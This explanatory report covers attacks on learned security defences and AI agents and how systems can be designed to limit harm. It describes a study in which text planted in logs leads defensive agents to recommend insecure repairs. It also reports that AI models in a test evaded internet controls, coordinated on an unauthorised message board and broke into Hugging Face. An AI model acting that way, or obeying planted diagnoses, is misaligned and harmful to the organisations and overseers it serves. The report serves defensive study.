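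In 2021 researchers mostly studied robustness and learning during deployment as separate problems, and *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* found that this was still true for malware detection. General-purpose language models may depend less on having seen a particular kind of attack before. The triage system at Hugging Face, discussed below, flagged an intrusion unlike any the company had handled, but one success doesn't show how often such a system would miss an intrusion.

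### Making a defender disrupt its own network

When a detector only raises alerts, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but when software acts on those alerts automatically, a false alarm can do direct damage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that a defensive agent may stop programs, disconnect systems or wipe machines. An attacker who can provoke those actions can make the defender's own agent cause the disruption.

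Suppose an attacker makes 200 healthy machines look infected, and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one. The checks take more than 33 hours, and a real infection may wait in the queue. An agent with permission to isolate machines could take all 200 offline within minutes. Requiring an analyst to approve each isolation would prevent that outage but cause the delay, which is usually less harmful.

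The attack is easier against an agent that intervenes readily. With rewards like those in the simulators, an agent may do best by restoring a machine on slight suspicion, so an attacker would need little false evidence to make it interrupt someone's work. Settings that make an agent respond quickly to a stealthy intruder also make it respond quickly to weak false evidence.

According to Hoffman, the antivirus company Kaspersky was accused in 2015 of a similar tactic, uploading fake malware samples to VirusTotal so that competing products would flag legitimate files. Kaspersky denied it. Hoffman worried less about the blocked files than about the loss of trust, because a customer whose antivirus keeps deleting good software may stop relying on it. Barreno and colleagues had warned of the same danger in 2006.

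Experiments have tested the broader idea of steering a defender with false evidence. Pasquini and colleagues cite two studies in which attackers influenced reinforcement-learning defenders by tampering with the signals they received. Both studies assumed the attacker already had considerable control inside the network. Such an attacker has other ways to cause an outage, though provoking the defender may hide who caused it. Lohn and Hoffman present induced disruption as a possibility, and the Kaspersky case remains an allegation, so the evidence doesn't show how often real attackers do this.

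### Logs that an outsider can write

Pasquini and colleagues studied attackers with no access to the network. A public website logs parts of what its visitors send, particularly when a request causes an error, so an outsider can write some of the text in its logs. An agent that investigates the errors will read that text. In this study, the text contained a false explanation of the errors and a repair that would make the system less secure, whereas an ordinary prompt injection gives the agent a new task.

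The study, first published in August 2025, used three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site), two agent designs and two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The three harmful repairs were adding an untrusted source of software, reverting a program to an older version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent, model and repair five times, for a total of 180 trials. The attacker did not know which model or agent the target used.

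On average, the agent chose the attacker's repair in 90 percent of trials. The rate was 97 percent on the social network and 82 percent on the hotel site, where outsiders could plant text only in recorded web addresses, whose format garbled it. GPT-4o chose the attacker's repair 96 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 84 percent. The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections on the combination that had been easiest to deceive, and none worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of those runs. The false explanations consistently got past three existing prompt-injection detectors.

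These rates probably overstate the danger from current agents. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, and the newer of the two was already harder to deceive. The test applications also had no real fault. The attacker's own requests caused the errors that set off the alarm, so the agents had no evidence of a real fault to weigh against the false explanation.

The trials also do not show how often an engineer would approve the repair, because a recommendation counted as a success. The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which they had looked up. An engineer who checked those details would find them correct and might then trust the rest of the diagnosis and approve the repair.

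The same researchers built a defence that replaces text from outsiders with neutral labels before the agent reads it, so a user name becomes something like "User#12". During setup, the defence identifies which parts of the telemetry an outsider can influence. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice that one user caused many errors. When the researchers repeated the attacks with this defence in place, every one failed, and the agents lost little of their ability to diagnose ordinary faults. The defence can miss text that enters the logs by a route nobody found during setup, and it does not cover attackers who can tamper with the agent's tools.

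Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to also work against AI-driven security operations centres, where agents investigate suspected intrusions, but they leave testing this to future work. If it does, their defence may be harder to use there. An agent investigating a break-in often needs to know exactly what the intruder typed, because those words and commands are the evidence, whereas an agent repairing a slow website rarely needs a visitor's exact input.

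### Speed, scale and the Hugging Face intrusion

The first argument for accepting these risks is that, as Lohn notes, every industry has too few security professionals, and analysts already spend much of their time on false alarms. If a model can investigate alerts, a company can use more sensitive detectors. Small organisations, which often run critical infrastructure on small budgets, may benefit most. Defenders also choose their own hardware, so they can run large models. An attacker's agent often has to either use whatever computing power it can take unnoticed from the victim's machines or exchange data with a distant server, which may also expose it.

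Speed helps less than people often assume, because copying data and scanning folders are already fast and a language model is slow by comparison. Lohn expects the largest gains in tasks that now take people a long time, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does.

Hugging Face says that it uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security telemetry, and that the connection between several such signals revealed its July 2026 intrusion. It then had agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

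Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their providers' safety filters blocked the work. The requests contained real attack commands, and the filters could not tell a defender studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The company now advises others to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

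However, the detection came late. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's account that the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. By the time the company responded, the intruder had collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that people had not reacted to the first signals quickly enough. In its disclosure, the company credits AI with finding and analysing the intrusion but does not describe any AI system as containing it.

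The case also can't show that a learned detector was necessary, because nobody knows how another tool would have performed on the same data. Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules in its existing products, but it had a commercial reason to do so and chose the rules after the attack was known.

OpenAI says its models carried out the intrusion while taking a cybersecurity test with certain safeguards switched off, and that they got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

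Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that before the break-in the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, but it had not applied them to this test. In both companies, much depended on where the monitoring was switched on and how quickly someone acted on what it found.

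### Would learned defences make states intrude earlier?

In January 2021, Hoffman considered what might happen if rival states relied on learned defences against each other. Hoffman explicitly presents a worst case, assuming that automated defences will eventually work at scale and that models will remain as easy to deceive as research suggests.

Suppose a state wants to be able to attack a rival's military network in a future war. If the network has a learned defence that outsiders can't buy or query, it is hard to design a reliable deception from a distance, and probing may alert the defender. Stealing the model or its training data would make this much easier, and planting a backdoor while developers are building the system might be better still. Both require breaking in long before any war.

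The defender also has a reason to break into the rival's network, which is to learn which deception the rival has prepared. This would help because retraining a model against one deception can leave it open to another, as happened with Novo and Morla's hardened traffic detectors. A defender who knew which deception to expect could block the attack on many systems at once by ordinary means, such as fixing the software flaw it uses.

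Each state might regard its own break-ins as precautions, but the other would have trouble telling them from the start of an attack. A state that discovers an intrusion into its training systems can't easily tell whether the intruder copied the model for defensive use or found a fatal weakness. Hoffman expected this uncertainty to be most dangerous in a crisis. A prepared deception may also stop working when the defender retrains, so the state that prepared it may be tempted to use it first.

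Research since 2021 supports parts of this reasoning. Nasr and colleagues deceived Google's Magika far more often when they had access to the exact model than when they had only a single similar one, so access to the real model is valuable. But training more similar models made up much of the difference, and an attacker can do that without breaking in. States can sometimes buy what they need. Hoffman cites a report that a unit of the Chinese army was purchasing foreign antivirus products, probably to find ways past them.

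Hoffman's first assumption has not yet come true, and the forecast remains largely untested, because defensive systems that learn a whole response strategy are still confined to simulators and test networks. Hoffman also considered two other ways the technology might develop, both of which leave some pressure to intrude. If researchers learned to build truly robust models, defenders would have less reason to spy on attackers, but attackers would have more reason to sabotage models during development. If models stayed easy to deceive, attackers would not need to break in early, but defenders might need to.

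The Hugging Face intrusion somewhat supports Hoffman's fear of misreading. When the company published its disclosure on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not which model the agent used. The intrusion looked deliberate, but OpenAI later described it as an unintended result of models trying to solve a test. Hugging Face called in outside specialists and the police. A government that found the same activity in a military network during a crisis might act before it had an explanation.

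### Effects in both directions

Lohn takes a broader view than Hoffman, covering AI in attack as well as defence. Lohn collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker, nine that it favours the defender, and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, then considers how AI might change each one. The paper identifies 44 likely effects but does not determine which side gains overall. Lohn calls the individual judgements preliminary and uncertain.

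Several of these effects weaken the case for early intrusion. States now break into networks in advance partly because an attack takes a long time to prepare. If AI shortens preparation, a state that only wants to keep the option of attacking has less need to maintain access to its rival's systems. It would still want to gather intelligence, so intrusions would not stop altogether.

AI could also increase or reduce the temptation to use an attack before the flaw it exploits is fixed. If AI helps defenders find and fix flaws sooner, an attacker who knows of one has less time to use it. But if AI also helps attackers find new flaws, losing one matters less to them.

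Captured software might even reduce the uncertainty that Hoffman feared. An investigator who recovers an attacking agent could test what conditions would make it do damage, and so learn something about its owner's intentions. The owner could defeat such a test by planting a harmless agent and updating it later.

Other effects make conflict more dangerous. More attacks make it more likely that one will go further than the attackers intended. States may also let agents make decisions for the sake of speed before the agents are reliable enough. If a few AI systems defend much of the internet, one weakness could expose all their customers at once. Developers might reduce that risk by making the systems vary their methods.

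Lohn is particularly concerned about the removal of manual controls. A car without a steering wheel, or an industrial plant without a control console, leaves people no way to take over if an attacker compromises the AI that operates it. Even where the controls remain, people may forget how to use them. Similarly, security analysts who spend a few years mostly approving an agent's recommendations may become less able to spot a false diagnosis or to investigate an intrusion when the agent is unavailable.

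## Designing systems that survive a deceived component

Nobody has built a learned component that attackers can't deceive, so designers also need to limit what a deceived component can do. Evtimov and colleagues treat this as an ordinary problem in systems security, where engineers have long built secure systems out of insecure parts. They borrow Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 principle that, since perfect security is usually impossible, the designer should make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

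A deceived component can also cause errors in others. In the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, models often took other models' outputs as input. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next received data its developers had never planned for, and the odd outputs that resulted could help an attacker find more effective inputs.

### Limits outside the model

An attacker who makes 200 healthy machines look infected may get a network's defensive agent to isolate them all. If separate software refuses more than ten isolations an hour, then

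machines lost ≤ 10 × hours until someone steps in.

If staff take three hours to notice, the company loses at most 30 machines, no matter how the attacker deceived the agent. The software can also block the agent from isolating certain machines, such as the payroll server. These limits hold only if the agent can't change them. CaMeL puts its checks in an ordinary interpreter for the same reason.

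A fixed limit also restricts the agent when it is right. A real worm that infects 40 machines an hour would outrun an agent that can isolate ten. The company could let the agent ask a person to raise the limit, but then the response has to wait for that person.

The principle of least privilege limits harm in a similar way by giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA apply this principle to AI agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title covers current systems.) The agencies recommend that companies let agents connect only to listed addresses where possible, route those connections through a monitored gateway, run agents on single-use machines,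 and build a way to stop an agent quickly.

The agencies wrote this advice for agents that exceed their instructions on their own. They classify actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor as a different kind of incident, because the agent was instructed to take them. But the same limits also help against deception, because a gateway that blocks unlisted addresses does so regardless of why the agent tried to reach them.

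NIST, NSA and CISA also tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet before they broke into Hugging Face. Limits on agents therefore need testing like any other defence, and the agencies recommend that both people and AI systems try to break them before a company relies on them.

### Human approval and its weak point

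A company can't have someone approve everything an agent does, but it can require approval for actions that can't be undone. If the agent proposes 300 actions a day and an analyst takes five minutes to check each one, the checks take 25 hours. If only 12 of those actions are irreversible, checking those takes one hour. The agent could isolate a laptop without approval because that is easy to undo, but it would need approval to wipe the laptop or send a payment.

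Human approval helps only if the person can notice that the agent is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 percent of the images when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

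These readers had the image in front of them and still often followed the bad suggestion. An analyst who sees only an agent's summary of an intrusion has less chance of catching an error, especially if the summary mixes a false diagnosis with true details, as it did in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. The analyst could look at the evidence and form an opinion before reading the agent's recommendation. That takes longer, which is another reason to require human approval only for actions the company can't undo.

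### Something to fall back on

Musser and colleagues warn that removing one component from a complex system can change the rest in ways that are hard to predict. A company that wants to be able to switch off a compromised component therefore has to test the system without it before an emergency.

It also has to decide what happens in the meantime. If a mail filter stops working, the mail system can deliver every attachment, which exposes the staff, or hold every attachment, which lets an attacker stop the company's mail by disabling the filter. An older set of rules may be a reasonable compromise. For example, Google's earlier tools for identifying file types sent fewer malicious documents to the right scanner than Magika does, but they would be better than nothing. If the fallback is manual work, people have to keep practising it, because they may forget how, as Lohn warns.

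An attacker may also prefer to face the fallback. In Anthropic's coding tests, a safeguard diverted many of Claude Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, and every successful prompt injection was among those diverted requests. A fallback that an outsider can trigger needs to be about as hard to deceive as the system it replaces.

### When two detectors fail together

Adding a second detector seems to promise a large gain. The chance that both miss an attack is

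P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two detectors each miss 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, the second misses 10 percent of the attacks that get past the first, so the pair misses 1 percent. If the second detector tends to miss the same attacks as the first, adding it helps less.

| Attacks missed by the first detector that the second also misses | Missed by both, out of 10,000 attacks |
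|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 100 |
| 30% | 300 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 100% (identical failures) | 1,000 |

Deliberate deceptions can put a pair of models near the lower rows of the table. Nakkiran used the standard method to make pictures to fool one image classifier, and about half of them also fooled a newly trained one. Nasr and colleagues altered files to fool one copy of Magika, and those files fooled a second copy 35 percent of the time.

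Ordinary software has the same problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to one specification. The researchers ran every program on a million test cases. In 1,255 of them, at least two programs failed, about ten times as many cases as independent failures would have produced. Different students had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

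Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A company that uses one language model to check another therefore can't assume that the checking model will detect the other's errors.

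Malware detectors also fail together because attackers select files that evade many detectors at once. The EMBER2024 collection includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal initially missed. If VirusTotal's roughly 70 products each independently missed half of all new malware, all of them would miss a given file about once in 10²¹ cases. Shared training labels probably explain some of the overlap, but malware authors also test files on public scanners before release, which would produce joint failures even among products that had nothing in common.

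Attackers can also defeat a combination of defences by attacking it directly. In 2017 Warren He and colleagues attacked several published combinations of weak defences against deceptive pictures, and found that an attacker who took the whole combination into account still succeeded with small changes to the pictures.

Detectors that use different kinds of evidence are harder to fool at the same time. A malware author can add harmless text to a file without changing what the program does when it runs, so a detector that watches the running program may catch what a file scanner missed. Evtimov and colleagues expect that combining unrelated types of input will usually require more effort and resources from attackers, and they call for research on how much it requires from defenders. They also noticed that physical objects designed to fool a vision system succeeded in some video frames and failed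 in others. A system could treat that inconsistency as a sign of attack.

How the system combines its detectors also matters. Suppose each of two detectors wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless files, independently of the other. A system that blocks a file when either detector flags it will wrongly block 19,900 of every million harmless files, almost twice as many as one detector would. A system that blocks a file only when both flag it will wrongly block 100, but it will miss any attack that evades either detector. If each detector independently misses 10 percent of attacks, this system will miss 19 percent.

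A useful second layer of defense can still fail when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic's probes stopped most injections against Fable 5.1, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario. The probes would protect a system much better if it stopped responding after a few suspicious attempts.

### Frozen versions and staged updates

A company can keep training a model without immediately releasing every change to users. A frozen version serves them while developers train a candidate on newer data. The developers test the candidate, release it to a small share of users and extend the release if nothing goes wrong. They keep the old version so they can return to it.

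The test needs data that outsiders can't add to, with labels that people have checked. It should include old attacks as well as new ones. After repeated hardening, some of Novo and Morla's traffic detectors missed almost all of the original malware, and testing them on a protected set of that malware would have exposed the fault before release. Developers should also compare each candidate model with a fixed older version, because a slow attack can change the model too little each week to show up in any comparison with last week's version.

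A small test can miss a small drop in a filter's accuracy. If a filter misses 3 percent of malware and the test has 1,000 malicious files, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about half a percentage point. With 10,000 files, it moves the rate by about 0.17 points. Even a large test won't reveal a backdoor if none of the files contains its trigger. Protected data also go out of date, and the developers can refresh them only with recent files, some of which attackers wrote.

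Gradual release limits the damage from faults that the test misses. Suppose a faulty filter would let through 500 malicious attachments a day across all customers, and staff need two days to notice. A full release would let 1,000 through in that time, while a release to 1 percent of customers would let through about ten. But staff may well take longer to notice a fault that lets through only five a day.

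In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent Windows customers a faulty file describing what its security software should look for. It did so without a staged release, and about 8.5 million machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The fault was an ordinary programming error unrelated to machine learning, but the incident shows that restoring an old version doesn't undo the damage the new one has done. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for such files.

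Freezing the model's parameters isn't enough for a language-model agent with lasting memory, because the agent also learns through its notes. The company would have to save copies of the memory and be able to restore one from before the attack. Restoring that copy would also erase every legitimate note made after it was saved. Records of where each note or training example came from can reduce that loss by showing which ones to remove.

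### What waiting costs

The older model stays in service while its replacement is tested. Suppose 1,000 files from a new malware family arrive each day, and the older model stops 600 of them while the replacement would stop 950. A week of testing then lets through 2,450 more files. If a bad update would let through 100,000 files before being withdrawn, the week of testing is worthwhile only if it prevents such an update at least once in about 41 releases.

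Companies seldom know these numbers in advance. Alam and colleagues' Android detector did far worse when it went more than five years without updates than when it was updated monthly. A week's delay should hurt detection much less on average, though it could matter a great deal when a new attack spreads quickly.

Developers can shorten the wait by blocking a known malicious file with a simple rule while the model is still in testing. A person can read such a rule and see what it does. But CrowdStrike's faulty file came through a channel meant for such quick changes, so these rules need staged release too, even if each stage lasts minutes instead of days.

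Defences need to be updated throughout a system's life. In June 2026 NIST described a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails on an AI system can withstand every prompt from an attacker who adapts, and used it to argue for continual monitoring and updating. The proof establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find one, which a company would need to know to decide how often to update.

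### Europe's requirements for systems that keep learning

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. It gives no figures and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

Developers of a system that keeps learning while in use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system biased against one group. If developers retrain it on its own decisions, the bias grows. A malware detector that labels its own training data can go wrong in much the same way.

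A separate paragraph of the article requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and deceptive inputs. The article also allows them to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. It therefore assumes that components will fail, but it doesn't require redundant components to fail independently.

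*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Much automated cyber defence may also fall outside them. The Act treats some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but one of its recitals excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, but an amendment postponed this. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. For AI in many products already covered by EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)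 gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Those standards are meant to help developers work out what an "appropriate level" means in practice. Until the article applies, there can be no evidence that enforcing it makes systems more secure.

### Pre-approved changes to medical software

Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes each change, how the maker will develop, test and release it, and what effects it may have. Once the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.

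For example, the maker of a scan-reading program might plan to retrain it every three months and release the new version only if it still finds 95 percent of tumours in a protected set of scans. This is the staged update described above, with a regulator reviewing the test before the maker knows its result, so the maker can't quietly lower the standard when a new version falls short. Similarly, under the AI Act, a system that keeps learning doesn't need another assessment for changes that its developer specified at the first one.

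Such a plan suits foreseeable changes better than attacks. A maker can plan for a new model of scanner, but can't list the deceptions that someone will invent next year. If stopping one requires a change outside the plan, the maker may need a new authorisation, which could delay the repair.

The reasoning behind these plans is sound, but there is little evidence about their results. No published study appears to compare devices updated under a plan with similar devices whose makers applied for approval of each change. The approach also depends on the protected test data resembling the patients the device will be used on.

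### NIST's drafts and what they rest on

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and most of the newest material is unfinished. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition of their taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, so it doesn't set a required level of robustness for products.

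NIST is still developing more practical instructions. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* aims to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions planned for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. By October 2026 NIST had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive models. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that links AI to NIST's broader framework for managing cybersecurity.

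The October advice from NIST, the NSA and CISA is the most specific about limiting harm, and it also covers recovery. The agencies advise companies to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work. Much of the advice draws on established security practice. Security teams have long experience with least privilege and rehearsed shutdowns, but there is much less evidence on how well these measures contain a capable agent. The best measurements so far come from tests of particular designs such as CaMeL, which stopped new actions but left some tasks unfinished.

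Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by following the agencies' advice on reporting, which is to set criteria for near-misses as well as incidents and to share information with the government and the public. Reports of near-misses would be especially useful because they could show which limits stopped an agent in practice, whereas incident reports mostly describe the limits that failed.
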